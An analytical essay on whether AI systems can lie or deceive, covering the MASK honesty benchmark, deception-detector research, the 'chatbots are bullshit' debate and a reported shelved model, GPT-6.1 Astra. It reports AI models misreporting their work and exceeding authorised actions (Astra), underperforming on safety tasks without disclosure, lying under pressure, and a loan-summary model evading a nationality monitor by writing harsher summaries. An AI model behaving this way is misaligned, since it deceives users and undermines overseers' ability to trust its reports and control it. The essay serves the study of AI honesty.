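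The computer's answer is inaccurate if it has content and that content doesn't match the world. Someone who thinks all content comes from conscious people can accept this, because people gave the words their meaning. The computer misled the coastguard if its answer caused him to believe something false. That requires a mind only in the coastguard, and a stopped clock could have misled him too. Even a true answer could have misled him. If the computer had said only that the lamp was working at 3.05, he might have concluded that it failed soon afterwards.

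On the usual definition, a person lies if she says something she believes to be false and intends her listener to accept it as true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) adopts this definition for language models. A liar therefore needs beliefs and intentions, but what she says may turn out to be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", a prisoner tells his captors that a friend is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the friend is somewhere else, but the captors go to the cemetery and find the friend there. Many people would say the prisoner lied.

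Some philosophers argue that lying doesn't require an intention to deceive. Thomas Carson imagines a student who tells the dean that he didn't cheat. Both know that he did, but the dean punishes only students who confess. The student seems to be lying, although he doesn't expect the dean to believe him.

To deceive someone is to mislead them, and not just by accident. Many philosophers think this requires an intention to mislead, so the deceiver must have some idea of what the victim will believe. Biologists often use the word for animals that may have no such idea.

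### Predatory fireflies

In North America, male fireflies of the genus *Photinus* flash as they fly at night. A female of the same species who is ready to mate answers with a flash timed in a way typical of the species. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, imitate the answer. When a male comes down to mate, the *Photuris* female tries to eat him.

The biologists William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki define deception in a way that covers this case. Roughly, a signal is deceptive if:

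1. a receiver registers the signal;
2. the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if the signal meant that something was so; and
3. it isn't so.

Flying down would be appropriate if the flash came from a female of the male's own species. Instead it came from a predator, who gets a meal. We can say all this without knowing whether fireflies are conscious, or whether the predator has any idea what the male takes her for. However, the definition assumes that the flash normally means something. On Millikan's theory of content, it means that a mate is there, because flying down helped the male's ancestors only when there was one.

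The trick works only while most answers are honest. Suppose a male gains 10 units by mating and loses 60 if a predator eats him. If 1 answer in 10 comes from a predator, flying down is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 units on average. If predators gave more than 1 answer in 7, males would do better to ignore every answer, and the trick would stop working.

A computer program could deceive in the same sense. Suppose people grade a program's work by reading its reports, without checking them. The program gets a better grade if it writes that all the tests passed, whether or not it ran any. Since training strengthens whatever earns good grades, it may strengthen this false report because the graders believe it. The program doesn't have to want anything from them for this to happen. It is less obvious what corresponds to the firefly's meal, since a good grade doesn't benefit a program as food benefits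 an insect, but the grade does explain why the false reporting persists.

The fireflies' kind of deception doesn't need belief, but deception that works by anticipating what someone will think requires belief, or at least something that functions like it. The difference matters in practice because a firefly whose signal stops working may have nothing else to try, whereas someone who wants her victim to believe something can look for another way to convince him.

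### Accuracy and honesty

The computer's answer to the coastguard can be true or false. The answer can also match or contradict what the computer otherwise treats as true, which is the time it uses when looking for the cause of the failure or answering anyone else. In each cell of the table, the lamp failed at 3.20.

| | The answer matches what the computer otherwise treats as true | The answer contradicts what the computer otherwise treats as true |
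|---|---|---|
| True answer ("3.20") | Its clock is right. It records 3.20 and says 3.20. | Its clock is slow, so it records 3.10. Its owner wants to blame the 3.20 power cut, so it says 3.20. |
| False answer ("3.10") | Its clock is slow. It records 3.10 and says 3.10. | Its clock is right, so it records 3.20. Its owner wants to protect the power company, so it says 3.10. |

Correcting the clock would fix the honest mistake at the bottom left, but it wouldn't make the computer honest in either case on the right. If the clock were correct and the owner still wanted to blame the power cut, the computer would give the true time, but only because the truth now suited its owner.

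Someone who only marks answers right or wrong would miss this, because she would treat the two false answers alike and give full marks to the answer at the top right. Ren and colleagues complain that developers often present tests of factual accuracy as tests of honesty, which makes a model look more honest just because it knows more.

The table assumes there is something the model otherwise treats as true. Smolin and Wilder provide some support for this. They predicted models' decisions from a single inferred degree of belief, and for the most capable models, the predictions stayed accurate even when they fitted the method on two subjects and tested it on a third. A weaker model may have no settled view on a question, in which case it makes little sense to ask whether its answer is honest.

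A contradiction also isn't necessarily a lie. The computer might answer the coastguard from an old copy of its log while using a new copy for everything else. It would then contradict itself because of a software fault, not because it had any reason to hide the time.

### How MASK measures honesty

MASK is a three-step test with about 1,500 cases. Ren and colleagues published 1,000 of them and kept the rest back to check whether developers were training models to do well on the test. Each case concerns a question with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%).

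First, a prompt gives the model a reason to say something false. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six types of prompt. Some require the model to hide a well-known fact, or one its instructions gave it privately. Others require it to stand by a falsehood it has already told, invent statistics, finish a draft that contains falsehoods, or write disinformation.

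Second, the researchers ask the model about the same claim three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no claim. They count consistent answers as the model's belief. If the answers conflict, they say the model has no belief about the claim. They skip this step when the instructions supplied the fact.

Third, another language model works out what each answer says about the claim, and a program compares the results. An answer given under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the belief, even if the belief was false. An evasive answer doesn't count as a lie. The program scores accuracy separately by comparing the belief with the facts.

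Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Ten leading models from early 2025 lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of cases, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Highly capable models tended to have accurate beliefs in over 70% of cases. Developers have since replaced these models, but the results show that a model can have accurate beliefs and still lie often. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were generally more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

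The way MASK scores honesty may explain part of that fall. A model can't lie in a case where it has no belief, and Ren and colleagues found that larger models gave consistent answers more often, so they had more opportunities to lie. The honesty score, which is 100% minus the rate of lying, can also overstate how often a model is honest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4%, but no leading model was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases, so in at least 27.4% of cases Claude either evaded the question or had no consistent belief.

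The researchers checked their method in two ways. When they labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. They also told GPT-4o to step out of its role and asked whether it had just lied. Its answers agreed with MASK's verdict in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or dishonest. The second check is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model could have reread its answer and noticed that it was false without remembering any intention to deceive.

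Ren and colleagues don't test for the intention to deceive. They chose situations in which a false answer could plausibly deceive somebody, and assume the intention from the situation. MASK therefore shows that models contradict what they say elsewhere when it would be convenient, but whether this is lying depends on why they do it.

### Strategic and reflexive deception

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that we often can't tell why an AI says what it does. Testing a deception detector, such as a probe, requires examples that are clearly deceptive or clearly honest, and they think researchers don't yet have enough of these.

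They are interested in strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. Following Robert Mitchell and Nicholas Thompson's framework for animal deception, they distinguish it from simpler kinds. A stick insect deceives just by looking like a stick and can't stop doing so. An opossum plays dead by instinct, and only when something threatens it. A poker player who bluffs acts because of what she expects her opponent to think, and would act differently if that expectation changed.

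Behaviour that looks deceptive can have more than one explanation. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may want its owner to believe that it needs the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining in the same way when its owner is plainly sceptical, a learned habit is the better explanation.

Smith and colleagues discuss a language model whose behaviour is similarly ambiguous. Researchers trained it to summarise loan applications, and another copy of the model used the summaries to decide who got a loan. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have planned to hide what it was doing,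 or it might have acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some applicants. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, because the task was so narrow, but they say someone would need to investigate. Either way, it looks like deception under the definition used for the fireflies.

Role-play creates a different difficulty. In one MASK prompt, the model plays a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. After a security breach, the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answers yes, which MASK counts as a lie. But Gemini also describes itself snapping to attention, with adrenaline in its veins. It seems to be writing a scene, and novelists aren't lying when they write a character who lies.

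Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in ordinary use. All but one judged most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real users. Asked who had written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. These answers make it hard to dismiss the explanation that a model was knowingly playing a part when it gave the false answer, but they don't prove it, because a model might not consider whether a prompt is realistic until someone asks.

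In another example, a user asks a dangerous question about viruses, says that the right answer will help him build a biological weapon, and asks for a single letter. The model Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter, then added that its answer was a deliberate attempt to disrupt his plans. The wrong answer looks like a lie told for a good reason, but someone trying to fool him would not have admitted it. Gemma may have been looking for a way to refuse while still obeying the instruction to give a letter, or it may have tried to deceive him and done it badly.

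### When the prompt changes the belief

MASK compares what a model says under pressure with what it says in a neutral setting. This works only if the model keeps the same belief under pressure. Smith and colleagues tested whether a prompt could change a model's belief by telling Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then said it was Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, the effect was much weaker. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen had probably changed what it believed about itself, in which case it was wrong about its name but wasn't lying.

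That is less strange than it may seem, because a model doesn't have the lifetime of evidence that a person has about who she is. It has little besides its training and instructions to indicate which product it is. The MASK prompts had a much weaker effect, since models almost always gave their real identity again after the researchers told them to stop role-playing and describe themselves.

Smith and colleagues attribute beliefs using Dennett's intentional stance, so they don't require a believer to have experiences or an inner sentence that states what it believes. On this view, an unconscious system could in principle deceive someone strategically. It is hard to find out whether a particular system has done so, because we usually infer what someone believes from what they want and do. If a man wants to cross a river but won't use the bridge, we can infer that he thinks it is unsafe.

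With a chatbot, we often lack two of the three. We can guess what an animal wants, since it has to eat and avoid being eaten, but it is unclear what a language model wants, if anything. A chatbot also acts mostly by producing words, so when it says one thing to one user and the opposite to another, there may be no further action that shows which it believes. Smith and colleagues suggest studying agents that write software or carry out other tasks, since what an agent does may contradict what it says. They also allow that for some models, there may be no definite answer about what they believe.

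Smith and colleagues think that looking for known falsehoods instead of intentions to deceive would help with these problems, but not enough. A researcher would still have to know what the model believed in that context, and whether words in a story count as false.

Reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers can also help. If the model writes that it will hide something from the user, the case for strategic deception is strong. But a detector trained only on such cases might just be recognising the written plan, and could miss a model that planned to deceive without writing anything down.

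### Can ChatGPT intend to deceive?

Giannakidou and Mari deny that ChatGPT can deceive anyone intentionally. They write that it "cannot deceive or mislead", but soon afterwards they say it can do both unintentionally. These statements are consistent only if "deceive" means intentional deception the first time and something closer to what fireflies do the second. On their account, ChatGPT can mislead people when its information is incomplete or unreliable, or when its algorithms go wrong. But to deceive someone intentionally, it would have to judge that some information was untrustworthy, check it against the facts, and present it as reliable anyway.

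One argument that ChatGPT can't lie or deceive is that it can't judge whether information is true (a "veridicality judgment"), but that premise is doubtful for systems that can check their information. For example, the lighthouse computer at the bottom right of the table has a camera and a good clock. It relies on the time they give to look for the fault, but gives the coastguard a different time.

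They could reply that the owner decided to deceive the coastguard and the computer only obeyed. However, a press officer who tells a lie on her employer's orders is still lying, while an actor who speaks false lines on a director's orders isn't, because the audience knows it is watching a play. So obeying an order doesn't settle the matter, and we also need to know whether the computer treats its answer as something the coastguard will believe. If it would answer differently after being told that the coastguard already knew the time, it would be more like the poker player than the opossum.

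None of these conditions explicitly requires experience. Someone who thinks that believing or intending requires consciousness will still say that an unconscious computer can't lie. They could follow Schwitzgebel's use of "belief*" and say that the computer lies*, meaning that it says something that contradicts what it believes* in order to make someone believe what it says. The coastguard would have the same reasons not to trust the computer.

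### Are chatbots bullshitting?

Giannakidou and Mari say that someone who asserts that it is raining without knowing whether it is must be lying or misleading, and therefore intends to deceive. But some people say things without caring whether they are true. In "On Bullshit" (1986), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that this is different from lying. A liar has to pay attention to what she thinks is true to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose. Frankfurt's example is a speaker who praises America's founders on the Fourth of July. The speaker wants the audience to think of him as a patriot, and isn't trying to deceive anyone about history.

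In "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that "bullshit" describes what chatbots produce better than "lies" or "hallucinations" does. They said such a program's purpose is to produce text that looks as if a person wrote it. The same process produces correct and incorrect answers, without any concern for the truth. They called this "soft" bullshit, which requires no intention to mislead anyone. In "hard" bullshit, speakers also try to mislead people about their aims. They were less sure that a chatbot does this, since it depends on whether we can attribute intentions to it.

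One reply is that a stopped clock doesn't care about the truth either, and nobody accuses it of bullshitting. Frankfurt was criticising people who could have cared. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could answer that a clock doesn't produce fluent sentences that readers take for sincere claims. This difference is important, but it mostly concerns the effect on readers, so accusing chatbots of bullshitting comes close to calling them misleading.

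One could also reply that the truth may affect what chatbots say. Frankfurt allows that a bullshitter may happen to be right, so it isn't enough to point out that chatbots usually are. Their accuracy might be a by-product of imitating text that is mostly true. But developers now also train models by rewarding answers that pass a check. A system that gives a correct answer because of such training isn't ignoring the truth the way Frankfurt's speaker does, even if it feels nothing about the truth.

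The accusation may therefore be right about only some answers. Suppose a model gives three different figures when asked neutrally for a statistic, then states one confidently in a press release. MASK doesn't count this as a lie, because it finds no belief for the figure to contradict, but the answer still looks a lot like bullshit. If the model gives the same figure each time and changes it only for the press release, it seems to have kept track of the right figure and departed from it, which is closer to lying.

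### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, went beyond what testers had authorised it to do, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in part on "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done".

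News outlets described the same finding in very different terms. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says the model was less reliable when it explained what it had done. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says it wasn't honest with testers about what it did and didn't do. The headline of Gangwar (2026) goes further and accuses it of lying: *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

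The published evidence clearly shows that some of the model's reports on its work were wrong. It is also reasonable to call these reports misleading, since a user who relied on one would misunderstand what the model had done, though it is unclear from the published accounts whether any tester believed them.

Deception is harder to establish. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the model did worse than the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, on two safety evaluations. The *Journal* did not name the evaluations, so we can't tell what OpenAI counted as deceptive, and we don't know how often it happened. Astra did relatively well in at least one test. OpenAI reported that in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol, another of the company's models. A successor could therefore do worse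 than Astra and still rarely deceive people.

The model might have deceived in the fireflies' sense if its training had rewarded false reports because graders believed them, but nobody has published evidence of this for GPT-6.1 Astra. Engadget reports that OpenAI will look for the root cause and train later models to behave correctly. A problem with GPT-6 Astra shows why the cause matters. According to Inc. Russia, that model did less than researchers asked on some safety tasks without telling them. OpenAI reportedly found no evidence of an intention to deceive, but suspected that training had accidentally rewarded the behavior.

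To show that GPT-6.1 Astra lied, OpenAI would need evidence that the model treated its reports as false when it made them. Suppose it wrote that it had run some tests when it hadn't. It might have made this error because it lost track during a long task, or because it wrote what such reports usually contain. The case for a lie would be stronger if the model wrote elsewhere that it hadn't run the tests, or avoided steps that depended on them. It would be stronger still if the model made fewer false reports after learning that the user could see a full record of its actions, since this would suggest that it took account of what the user would believe. OpenAI may have evidence of this kind, but the published reports don't contain it.

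A misleading report may also contain nothing false. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that two later models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work". If a model leaves out a known, unresolved obstacle, the user may wrongly conclude that the work is finished. MASK wouldn't detect this, because it counts only false statements. The omission isn't lying on the usual definition, but it could be deception if the model left the obstacle out to hide it from the user.
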